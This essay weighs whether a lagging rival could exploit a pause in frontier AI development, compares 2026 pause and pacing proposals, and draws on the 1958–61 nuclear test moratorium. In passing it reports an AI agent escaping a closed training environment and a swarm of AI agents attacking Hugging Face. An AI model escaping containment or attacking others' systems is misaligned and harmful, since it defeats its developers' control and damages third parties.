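# Can a Lagging Rival Exploit a Pause in Frontier AI Development?

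## What would it mean for a rival to exploit an AI pause?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies do this work, and the leading ones are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. The United States is therefore the leader, and China, its nearest competitor, is the follower.

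A pause in frontier AI would halt work on more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. People could still use existing models, and safety research could continue. In 2026 a US senator proposed legislation to impose a pause, and the heads of two leading AI companies proposed milder forms of restraint. A common objection is that a lagging rival would use the time to catch up, or would agree to stop and then continue in secret.

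### Pauses, pacing and compute

Developers train a model by running a program over huge amounts of text and other data, on many thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts the numbers (the weights) that determine how the model behaves. Compute means the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. In a paper on two scenarios for US–Chinese competition in 2028, Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". A pause would restrict how developers use their compute but would not take any away. Unless the terms forbade it, a country could keep buying chips and building data centres to use when the pause ended.

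A pause is one-sided if the leader halts while the follower remains free to continue, and mutual if both commit to halting. Companies have already tried one-sided pauses on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later wrote that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models that month, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI was arguing for rules that would also bind its competitors, so it had a reason to stress the disadvantage. The episode also involved rivalry between companies, which is quite different from rivalry between states.

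A mutual pause needs verification, so that each side can check that the other is keeping the agreement. Anthropic leaned towards this kind of pause in June 2026, when it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2026, which disputes the danger Anthropic had in mind). Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted the condition attached, that a pause be verified and cover several countries, including both the United States and China. They explained that one laboratory halting alone would fall behind and achieve much less.

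Pacing differs from a pause in that the developer works more slowly than it could but does not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means that companies take the time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. Because a leader that paces itself keeps advancing, a follower at full speed gains on it more slowly than it would during a pause.

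### What counts as a gain

A rival exploits a pause if the other side's restraint gives it a relative advantage that it would not have had if neither side had held back. By this definition, a rival can exploit a pause it never promised to join, and breaking such a promise may gain it nothing.

Some simple arithmetic makes the definition usable. Call the lead G, in months: the time a follower working at full speed needs to reach the level at which the leader now stands. For a leader that has halted, this is the follower's catch-up time. Suppose that both sides normally advance at the same speed, and that a period of restraint lasts P months. During it the leader moves at a fraction r of its normal speed and the follower at a fraction f. The lead at the end is then

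G − (f − r) × P

If neither side holds back, f and r are both 1 and the lead stays at G. For illustration, suppose the lead is nine months and the restraint lasts six. If the leader halts alone, r is 0, f is 1, and three months of lead remain. If the leader works at half speed while the follower continues at full speed, six months remain. If both halt and keep their word, the lead is still nine months, but if the follower secretly works at a third of its normal speed, the lead falls to seven. A follower overtakes a halted leader only if the pause is longer than the lead, so the argument needs to distinguish narrowing the gap from closing it.

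The assumption of equal speeds is doubtful. According to Amodei, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If that process favours whoever has the best models, the leader would have pulled further ahead without a pause, so the follower would gain even from a mutual pause that both sides kept. If the follower was already catching up before the pause, however, part of the narrowing would have happened anyway and should not be attributed to the pause. Either way, measuring the pause's effect requires knowing the earlier trend as well as the gap on the first and last days.

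### Four routes to an advantage

The simplest way to exploit a pause is open catch-up, in which the leader halts alone and the follower keeps working, as it has every right to do. This involves no secrecy, so the evidence would be public. The follower's new models would close on the leader's best one, on the same tests, faster than before the pause. Whether the follower could overtake the leader this way depends on the size of the lead, and some people think the lead is large enough for the United States to slow down by itself. *America First*, a commentary in mtslive on the July employee letter, argues that the need for a deal with China rests on the premise that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

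Secret advance is possible only during a mutual pause, because a follower that hasn't promised to stop has nothing to hide. The follower says it has stopped but secretly goes on training stronger models. Proof would have to come from inside records or testimony about a forbidden training run, or from traces such as chips and electricity use that no permitted activity explains. Such traces are hard to use as proof because running existing models for customers uses the same equipment as training new ones. Evidence might also emerge after the pause, if a side released a model that it could not have built in the time since the pause ended.

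A follower can also prepare without breaking any term of the pause and then break out. Under a ban on training, for example, it might stockpile chips, finish data centres, collect training data and keep its best engineers together. Breakout means ending one's own restraint, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage before the other side can answer. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the advantage is secure. The response window is the time after a breakout begins in which the other side can still answer without losing its position. How well the other side can use that window depends on its readiness, meaning whether it has maintained the staff, equipment and plans needed to resume quickly.

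Preparation alone is weak evidence of a plan to break out, because a government that fears a breakout by the other side will also keep itself ready, and the two can look the same from outside. To show that a rival used this route, one would want evidence of when it decided to break out, ideally documents that date the decision before the public break. One would also have to show that it secured a lasting gain before the other side caught up, since a rival can prepare for months and surprise everyone without doing so.

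The fourth route is copying what the leader already has. Knowledge spreads from leader to follower through publication, hiring, imitation and theft, a process known as diffusion. The most complete form would be stealing a model's weights, which would give the follower a finished model without the cost of training it. A cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Signs of copying would include traces of an intrusion in the leader's systems, large numbers of suspicious queries to its models, or a jump in the follower's abilities larger than its compute would explain.

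Rivals copy the leader's models even without a pause, so only the extra advantage they gain from a pause counts as exploiting it. A stolen model keeps its value longer when the leader has nothing newer. But a halted leader also stops producing better models to copy, and copying alone can help a follower catch up but not overtake. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument for American restraint even if China doesn't take part. It argues that restraint would slow China too, because American companies would have less capable models. In the formula above, f would fall along with r. If the follower lost a third of its speed in this way, the six-month halt would shrink the leader's lead by four months instead of six.

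### What people proposed in 2026

Most of the prominent proposals stop short of a pause. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI builds AI. The text, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The signers wanted the means to slow down if the need arose, but they did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international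 coordination to pace automated research*).

Amodei went further in September. He was worried by the speed of progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators standing access to its work, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei thought talk of slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

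*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself in a runaway loop), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei rejects a pause outright, writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

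On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of restraint. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it is still "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but proposes that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the rules.

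Under a shared ceiling, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait there until it can show its safeguards. Developers below the ceiling are allowed to keep advancing, so if the wait lasts longer than the leader's lead, the follower catches up without breaking or bending any rule.

The proposals for a full halt came from Congress. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development" and a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), he also wanted the federal government to work to prevent superintelligence worldwide. A bill followed on 23 September, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas as co-sponsor. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), it would halt development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written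 safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Because the law would be domestic, it would on its own produce a one-sided pause. Sanders also urged President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, which would make the pause mutual.

### The objection

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued against a halt on CNN on 13 September. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", he said (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". Trump made a similar argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Both remarks appear in *US speaker rejects AI pause, warns of losing edge to China* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Grenada Chronicle.

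Johnson describes open catch-up during a one-sided pause. His argument does not apply to a mutual pause, and an objection to that has to rest on secret work, breakout or theft. He also told the reporters that companies should slow down if they wanted to, but a voluntary slowdown by every American company would give China as much time to catch up as a compulsory one. Perhaps he thinks companies can reverse their own decision faster than Congress can repeal a law. That would be a point about readiness, but he did not make it.

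Company leaders share the worry but draw a milder conclusion. Anthropic wrote that the task for democracies is "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered the China argument in November by saying that the United States has other ways of holding China back, such as controls on chip exports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This argument supports pacing, and it would also support a pause if the pause were short enough.

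*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the same worry among AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. The comparison holds only if a player would benefit from racing ahead alone. Sanders denies this, because a superintelligence that escaped control would be "humanity's problem" whichever country had built it. If governments came to share that view, each would still want the other to stop, but would have much less reason to carry on alone. How far a rival can be trusted during a pause therefore depends partly on what it thinks it would gain by continuing.

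### Why the nuclear test moratorium

No state has yet paused frontier AI development, so evidence about how rivals behave during a pause has to come from other cases. From November 1958 to August 1961, the United States, Britain and their rival, the Soviet Union, suspended nuclear tests, the experimental explosions that show designers whether a new weapon works. All three kept their existing weapons and their laboratories open. They had made public promises not to test, but had signed no treaty and had no inspectors to check compliance. The moratorium ended when the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing and set off its first explosion within days. Enough archives on both sides have since opened for historians to investigate when Moscow decided to resume, what it had prepared, and what it gained.

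## What happened in the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961?

Designers relied on test explosions to prove new weapons, so a halt to testing would slow improvements to nuclear weapons. It would not limit their number, because governments could keep manufacturing proven designs. The US military and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed American nuclear weapons, wanted to keep testing partly to develop smaller weapons and "clean" ones that released less radioactivity. According to the *Summary of Print Volume III* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, they also argued that nobody could be certain the Soviet Union had stopped testing, and that both sides would build more weapons to make up for slower technical progress.

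The pressure to stop testing came largely from fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that open-air explosions scatter over great distances. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The American Bravo test of 1954 had a yield of 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of the crew. A few months later, US President Dwight Eisenhower told his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought a halt would improve the country's reputation.

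A halt could also preserve a lead. Early in 1958 a government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied how a test ban would affect each side's weapons programme. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), most of the members began as sceptics but came to think that continued testing would eventually let the Soviet Union narrow the American lead in advanced weapons. The book draws on the negotiating records and on interviews with participants, including Eisenhower, but the panel's findings were still secret, so Jacobson and Stein inferred them partly from Bethe's testimony to the Senate. They also suggest that a ban might have appealed to the Soviet Union, even though it was behind, because it would stop American progress too, relieve the Soviet economy, and make it harder for West Germany or China to get the bomb.

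### The Soviet Union stops first

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, passed a decree ending all Soviet nuclear tests. It appealed to the other nuclear powers to do the same and warned that if they did not, the Soviet Union would feel free to resume testing.

The suspension came at a convenient time for the Soviet Union, which had finished a long series of tests nine days earlier, sometimes setting off two or more explosions in a day. Bethe thought the Soviet planners had hurried to finish before the Americans began their own 1958 series. Eisenhower dismissed the suspension as a "gimmick", while Dulles admitted that Moscow had won a "certain propaganda victory". Dulles had expected the suspension and had urged the US government to stop testing first. The chairman of the AEC and a senior defence official replied that the coming American tests were too valuable to give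 up, and even Bethe agreed that they should go ahead.

The United States and Britain went on testing while the Soviet Union held off for six months. The Soviet suspension did affect American policy, however. Until then the United States had refused to discuss a test ban except together with other measures, above all an end to producing material for nuclear weapons. In late April Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study how to verify a test ban that was not tied to those measures, and to Washington's surprise the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed.

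The experts met in Geneva in July and August. They concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who could order an on-site inspection, and the later negotiations never settled these questions.

### Eisenhower's offer and the rush to test

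On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not resume. He would extend the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and talks on other kinds of arms control were making progress. Britain made a similar offer. Both governments proposed to begin talks on 31 October, which left them more than two months to test.

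Khrushchev accepted the date but called a one-year halt meaningless, because a year was "precisely the time required for preparing the next series of tests". Jacobson and Stein think he was right about the time needed for a series as large as the Western ones of 1958. But the same reasoning applied to his own suspension in March, because a country that has just finished a large series gives up little by stopping for a few months.

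All three governments tested up to the deadline. The United States brought forward shots it had planned for later, an effort that became known as "Operation Deadline". Khrushchev argued that Western testing had released the Soviet Union from its March promise, as the decree had said it would. Between 30 September and 25 October the Soviet Union set off 14 explosions, seven of them in the megaton range. The last American shot came shortly before midnight on 30 October. By then the United States had announced 174 nuclear explosions, Britain 21 and the Soviet Union 53, though the Americans and the Soviets had also held some unannounced tests. In 1958 alone the United States announced 66 and the Soviet Union 23.

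### A moratorium without an agreement

At the Conference on the Discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon Tests, the Americans took "discontinuance" to mean a suspension, while the Soviet delegation took it to mean a permanent end. The day before the talks opened, the Soviet Foreign Ministry said the country would continue testing until it had matched the number of Western tests since March. The Soviet Union then conducted two fairly small tests, on 1 and 3 November.

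On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained that the Soviet Union was still testing although the talks had begun. He said this relieved the United States of its obligation, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being" and he understood that Britain would too. On 29 November the Soviet delegate read out a declaration that his country had a right to test and was using it. In fact the Soviet tests had ended. Neither side announced another explosion on Soviet territory until 1961, and Jacobson and Stein found no public evidence of one. However, the journalist Earl Voss maintained that the US Defense Department had come to believe secret tests had probably taken place.

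The moratorium thus began without the three governments having all made the same promise. The closest they had to a common text was a United Nations General Assembly resolution, adopted on 4 November, which urged them not to test while the talks continued. The United States co-sponsored it, even though Eisenhower had offered to suspend testing for only one year. The resolution was only a recommendation, and the Soviet bloc voted against it.

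### The promises of 1959

The one-year US test suspension was due to end at the end of October 1959. By late summer Eisenhower had invited Khrushchev to the United States, and resuming tests might have wrecked both the visit and the talks. On 26 August the US government extended the suspension to the end of the year. Britain announced the next day that it would not test as long as "useful discussions" were under way.

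The Soviet Union followed on 28 August with the promise that matters most for the later dispute, resolving not to resume tests if "the Western Powers" did not resume theirs. *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes the Soviet news agency as saying that the Soviet Union would be free of its pledge "only in the case of resumption of nuclear weapons tests by them". The pledge had no closing date and did not require progress in Geneva. The American magazine Time observed that the United States could now either test first and lose the propaganda battle, or let the suspension stand. Moscow had obtained the ban without inspection that it had always asked for.

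That autumn the General Assembly expressed the hope that the three powers would continue their voluntary suspension. It did so by 76 votes to none, and this time the United States, Britain and the Soviet bloc all voted in favour. But new American data suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought in 1958, and in December a second meeting of scientists broke up in acrimony over the evidence. (The data were themselves mistaken, according to Burr and Montford.)

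On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the voluntary moratorium would expire two days later. He said that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would not do so without announcing it in advance, though he did not say how far in advance. His government took no steps to prepare its test sites, and officials told reporters that the statement was a bargaining tactic.

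Sir Michael Wright, a British delegate in Geneva, later wrote that Eisenhower had got "the worst of both worlds". The United States did not test, yet the Soviet government could now claim that the West had talked of resuming first. Khrushchev responded by repeating his own pledge twice in January 1960. He added that any state that resumed testing would find it hard to reconcile doing so with the decisions of the United Nations.

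### The French tests

France had taken no part in the moratorium and was building its own bomb. It told the UN General Assembly that it would give up its plans only if the existing nuclear powers stopped producing material for weapons, began converting their stockpiles to other uses and eliminated the missiles and aircraft that carried nuclear weapons. The Assembly asked France not to test, although France, the United States and Britain opposed the request. On 13 February 1960 France exploded a device of 60 to 70 kilotons in the Sahara.

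The Soviet government does not seem to have treated the French test of February 1960 as a Western resumption. A few months earlier, immediately after repeating Khrushchev's pledge in the Assembly, the Soviet delegate had warned that a French test "would not contribute to the success of the Geneva talks", but he did not say whether it would release the Soviet Union from the pledge. The Soviet delegation in Geneva did not mention the French tests there until 29 September 1960, by which time France had held two. If the Soviet government had thought the February test freed it to resume, it would have had little reason to stay silent for seven months.

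The two sides came closer to agreement that spring than at any other time during the moratorium. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend temporarily. The heads of government still had to settle how many inspections each country would accept and how long the suspension would last, and they planned to do so at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, and the summit collapsed.

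### The moratorium ends

John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and offered a series of concessions. The Soviet delegation now demanded that a three-man board run the inspection system, which would have given the Soviet member a veto. By the time Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June, the talks were deadlocked. Even so, Khrushchev told him that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his American counterpart the same. Two of Kennedy's aides reported these assurances in their books.

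At the end of August the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. The announcement came during a crisis over West Berlin, only days after the American delegate in Geneva had presented further concessions. The government blamed France's four nuclear tests and the tension over Germany. Referring to NATO, it said, "This aggressive bloc leaves the Soviet Union no other choice", in the translation printed by Time. It also disclosed that it had designs for bombs of 20 to 100 megatons.

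The first explosion followed about two days later, on 1 September, in the atmosphere over Soviet Central Asia, and opened the largest series of tests the Soviet Union had yet held. On 27 October the General Assembly asked the Soviet government not to carry out a planned test of 50 megatons or more, and only the Soviet bloc and Cuba voted against the request. The test took place three days later. Jacobson and Stein cite an estimated yield of 58 megatons, nearly four times that of Bravo. Bethe, who headed the American panel that evaluated the series, said the same bomb would have reached 100 megatons or more with a casing of uranium instead of lead.

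On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere, with no inspectors. The offer would have let the Soviet Union keep whatever it had learned from its first tests, but it was meant mainly to embarrass Moscow, and its drafters did not expect Khrushchev to accept. He rejected it on 9 September. By then Kennedy had ordered underground tests, which would cause no fallout. The first took place on 15 September and began only a minor series, because the United States was not ready for a major one.

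The United States resumed atmospheric tests on 25 April 1962. Britain had held an underground test on 1 March, and Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds from the archives that neither Britain's military nor its atomic scientists had pressed hard for one. The British government said the test was needed for technical reasons, but its real reason was to support the United States. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as they and Britain had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the moratorium.

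### Did the Soviet Union break a promise?

Historians describe the end of the moratorium differently. Jacobson and Stein, and also Moore, write that the Soviet Union broke it. Burr and Montford attribute its end to pressure for testing on both sides, with Khrushchev making "the first move". The end is hard to describe partly because the moratorium was never a single commitment. By 1961 the United States had promised only to give notice before resuming tests, Britain had promised not to test while the talks were useful, and the Soviet Union had promised not to test until the West resumed testing.

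One defense of the Soviet Union is that there was no agreement left to break. The three governments had signed nothing, and General Assembly resolutions did not bind them. Twenty months earlier, the United States had declared itself free to test, and it is hard to see why one side should stay bound after the other had released itself. Moscow also announced its decision before the first explosion, and Eisenhower had promised only that much. The Soviet preparations broke no promise either, because none of the pledges covered them.

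But the Soviet pledge did not depend on an American one. Khrushchev made it when the American suspension was due to end on a set date, and he repeated it after Eisenhower let that suspension lapse. His only condition was that the West not resume testing, and neither the United States nor Britain had resumed. The French tests are a weak excuse for breaking the pledge. France was a Western power, but it had never tested before, so it could not "resume". In Vienna, after France had already tested several times, Khrushchev named only the United States as a country whose tests would release him from the pledge.

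The Soviet Union therefore violated no agreement, but it did go back on its word. Kennedy felt that Khrushchev had personally deceived him, and the experience hardened Western demands for any future ban. In 1962 several neutral countries suggested combining a treaty against tests in the atmosphere with another voluntary halt to underground tests. The United States and Britain refused, and the British delegate explained, "Once bitten, twice shy." The treaty that the three powers signed in 1963 still allowed underground tests.

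## Did the Soviet Union gain from the moratorium?

The Soviet Union exploited the moratorium only if it ended up in a better position relative to the United States than if everyone had kept testing. Khrushchev broke his word, but that alone did not give the Soviet Union such an advantage. It might have gained one by testing in secret, by preparing new tests while American laboratories were idle, or by learning things in the autumn of 1961 that the United States could not soon match.

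### Secret tests

In July 1961 a panel of scientists chaired by the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported to Kennedy on the technical case for resuming tests. Its members included Bethe and, from the two American weapons laboratories, Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos and John Foster of Livermore. According to the summary in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* (1961), the panel did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret since November 1958. Some Soviet activity looked suspicious, but other technical work could explain it equally well. The lack of firmer evidence proved little, because the Soviet Union could have tested underground without Western intelligence detecting it.

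The panel also estimated that a limited number of secret underground tests in the kiloton range would very likely escape detection. Tests of up to about a megaton were also possible, but larger explosions would cost more, take longer, give designers less information and be more likely to be discovered. If the Soviet Union tested extensively in secret while the United States abstained, it could overtake American weapons technology in as little as three to four years.

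Harold Brown, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, agreed that the evidence settled nothing and therefore thought it prudent to assume that the Soviet Union might have been testing (*Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*, 1961). He wanted the panel to add that its estimate of three to four years ran "from whenever they start(ed)". If secret tests had begun in November 1958, the Soviet Union could have gained superiority as early as the end of 1961. Brown's assumption was a sensible precaution for a military planner, but it added no evidence. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, wrote on 3 August that he had no important new information.

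The uncertainty was weakening American support for the moratorium, whether or not anyone was cheating. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy had already decided to prepare for tests no earlier than 1962. *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* (Bundy, 1961) records him saying in August that the United States should resume testing "fairly soon". He added that if the government could not prove that the Soviet Union was not testing, it would have to emphasise the panel's finding, which meant justifying American tests by the possibility of Soviet ones.

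Later evidence points against secret Soviet tests during the moratorium. Russia's official list of Soviet tests, published in 1996, has none between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961, and it dates the first Soviet underground test to 11 October 1961. A government's own list is not independent proof, but this one includes many tests that the Soviet Union never announced, and by 1996 Russia had little reason to hide a few more.

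The autumn series offered another check on whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly. In September 1961 the CIA (1961) reasoned that if it had, it would design some of the new tests to exploit the results. Bethe, Foster and colleagues (1962) studied radioactive debris and other data from the series. In their January 1962 *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*, they judged that three of the megaton explosions were probably proof tests, which confirm that an existing design works, of devices from 1958. A fourth closely resembled another 1958 device. This suggests that designers were picking up where they had left off, but it is weak evidence against secret testing, because megaton tests would have been hard to hide. Secret testing would have helped most with small fission bombs, and there the group did find a marked new interest in boosting, which adds a little fusion fuel to a fission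 bomb to increase its yield. Three years of calculation and laboratory work could also explain that interest.

American intelligence had predicted something close to what Moscow did. In March 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, forwarded a report by Bethe's earlier panel on a possible test ban (Killian, 1958, *Transmittal of Report*). The report cites a 1957 intelligence estimate that if the Soviet Union badly needed to test and stood a reasonable chance of being caught, it would probably denounce the moratorium openly and make false accusations against the West. Twenty of the 44 Soviet tests in 1961 had yields above 100 kilotons, so secret underground testing could not have replaced most of the programme's larger experiments.

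### When did preparations begin?

The best evidence about the decision to resume testing comes from the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident. He describes a meeting on 10 July 1961 at which Khrushchev told nuclear scientists of the decision. Sakharov sent Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would favour the United States. He also warned that they would endanger the test ban talks, disarmament and world peace, according to the summary of the memoirs in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994). Khrushchev rejected the appeal and scolded him for meddling in politics.

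The meeting took place five weeks after Khrushchev assured Kennedy in Vienna that he would not test first, and seven weeks before the public announcement. It shows that, by 10 July at the latest, the Soviet government had decided to resume testing. Sakharov's account does not establish whether Khrushchev was lying in Vienna or changed his mind later, as the talks failed and the dispute over Berlin grew worse.

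Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, physicists who worked on the 50-megaton bomb with Sakharov, give a similar date in the same publication. They recall that the weapons designers began preparing to test new prototypes a month and a half before the announcement. Work on the giant bomb began in mid-July. They finished the final design report on 24 October, six days before the explosion. The bomb weighed more than 20 tons and was too big for the bomb bay, so engineers cut away part of the aircraft's fuselage to carry it.

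The most spectacular test of the series was therefore rushed, with work starting after the decision to resume testing. Adamsky and Smirnov write that it "was never a weapon" and had no military significance; its purpose was to show force.

Six weeks of work is a less plausible explanation for the rest of the series, which consisted of dozens of different devices. Khrushchev had said in 1958 that preparing a large series took a year, and Kennedy said in March 1962 that secret preparations had been under way for many months. American advocates of atmospheric testing went further, maintaining that Soviet laboratories had expected from the start of the moratorium to test in the atmosphere and had directed their research accordingly. Their account of Soviet intentions warrants some caution, because they wanted to show that the United States had to test in the atmosphere too.

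These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because designers can work on paper for years without knowing whether they will ever test anything, and a government can ready a test site before telling the designers. The historian David Holloway, also writing for the Cold War International History Project, warns that the Soviet programme was so compartmentalised that very few people saw all of it, and that participants' memoirs are often vague about dates. Adamsky and Smirnov are more reliable on when their own group received its orders than on what Khrushchev or the military had planned before then.

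The typed version of the September 1961 intelligence estimate, the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), says that Soviet technical reasons for testing had grown over time. This suggests that pressure to test built up gradually. Designers wanted lighter warheads, better use of scarce nuclear material, and both larger and smaller yields. The State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) lists defence against missiles as probably the most urgent reason. The analysts also thought that Western firmness over Berlin had almost certainly played a major part in the timing. The Soviet government could have had all these motives in 1961 without having entered the moratorium in 1958 intending to break it.

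### What the West did in the meantime

American weapons scientists also kept working during the moratorium. In 1960 and 1961 Los Alamos carried out 35 hydronuclear experiments, which detonated a bomb's conventional explosive around so little nuclear material that a chain reaction barely began. Each released nuclear energy equal to at most about half a pound of TNT. The experiments helped show whether an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, could set off a nuclear explosion.

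The United States kept these experiments secret. Whether they broke the moratorium depends on where one draws the line between a laboratory experiment and a nuclear test, which the three governments had never agreed on. The experiments released a tiny fraction of the energy of even a one-kiloton test, and designers could not have used them to learn how a new hydrogen bomb would perform, but American scientists did learn something useful about existing weapons.

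Laboratories on both sides also planned for the day when testing might resume. Solly Zuckerman, who was chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence at the time, later remarked that Britain had not realised American and Soviet experts were using the moratorium to plan the largest series of tests their countries had ever carried out. *For British eyes only*, a 1993 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about newly released British papers, reports the remark. As an adviser to an allied government, Zuckerman had seen the American programme, and he had no need to excuse the Soviet one.

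Some American officials, however, said that the laboratories had concentrated on weapons that could enter the stockpile without tests, because new tests seemed unlikely, and that this discouraged bold ideas. If they were right, the moratorium slowed American design work more than Soviet design work. But American experts still had ideas they wanted to try. According to Burr and Montford, the US Air Force had a list by October 1961 that included warheads later used on Pershing and Minuteman missiles.

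Preparation was therefore not a Soviet monopoly. The Soviet Union's distinctive advantage was that it knew when the moratorium would end.

### What American scientists had forecast

The March 1958 report allows a comparison between what American experts expected from a halt in testing and what happened. The Atomic Energy Commission forecast American weapons for it, and the CIA forecast Soviet ones. Both agencies assumed that tests would end on 1 September 1958, according to *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles) to the Chairman* (Quarles, 1958).

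Bethe's panel compared how large an explosion each country could get from warheads in the same weight class. Weight matters because a missile can lift only so much. A country that gets more yield per pound can put a powerful warhead on a smaller missile, which is easier to move or hide.

The report, as published by the State Department, predicted that by the end of 1958 the United States would have tested designs in every class from 100 to 20,000 pounds and would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all of them. The United States would still have room to improve its smallest and lightest weapons, and its "clean" ones. With inspectors and monitoring stations in place, the Soviet Union could not improve its weapons significantly by secret testing without a great risk of discovery, except at small yields. In April 1958, Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee concluded that a halt would leave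 the United States technically superior for at least several years.

The forecast had obvious weaknesses. It described its Soviet figures as necessarily speculative and its estimates for the end of 1958 as "mere extrapolations" from the past rate of progress. Analysts could measure the yield of a Soviet explosion fairly well from a distance, but had to infer the weight of the device. Lay (1958), in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, circulated the two detailed forecasts with the report, but the published version omits all five pages on American weapons and all 16 on Soviet ones. The actual halt also began two months later than the forecast had assumed, after both sides had rushed through more tests.

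Bethe was still confident in November 1958, after the moratorium had begun. He told Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, that the United States was in a far better position than the Soviet Union to continue developing weapons during a long halt. American scientists understood more about what happened inside a nuclear explosion, and the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield".

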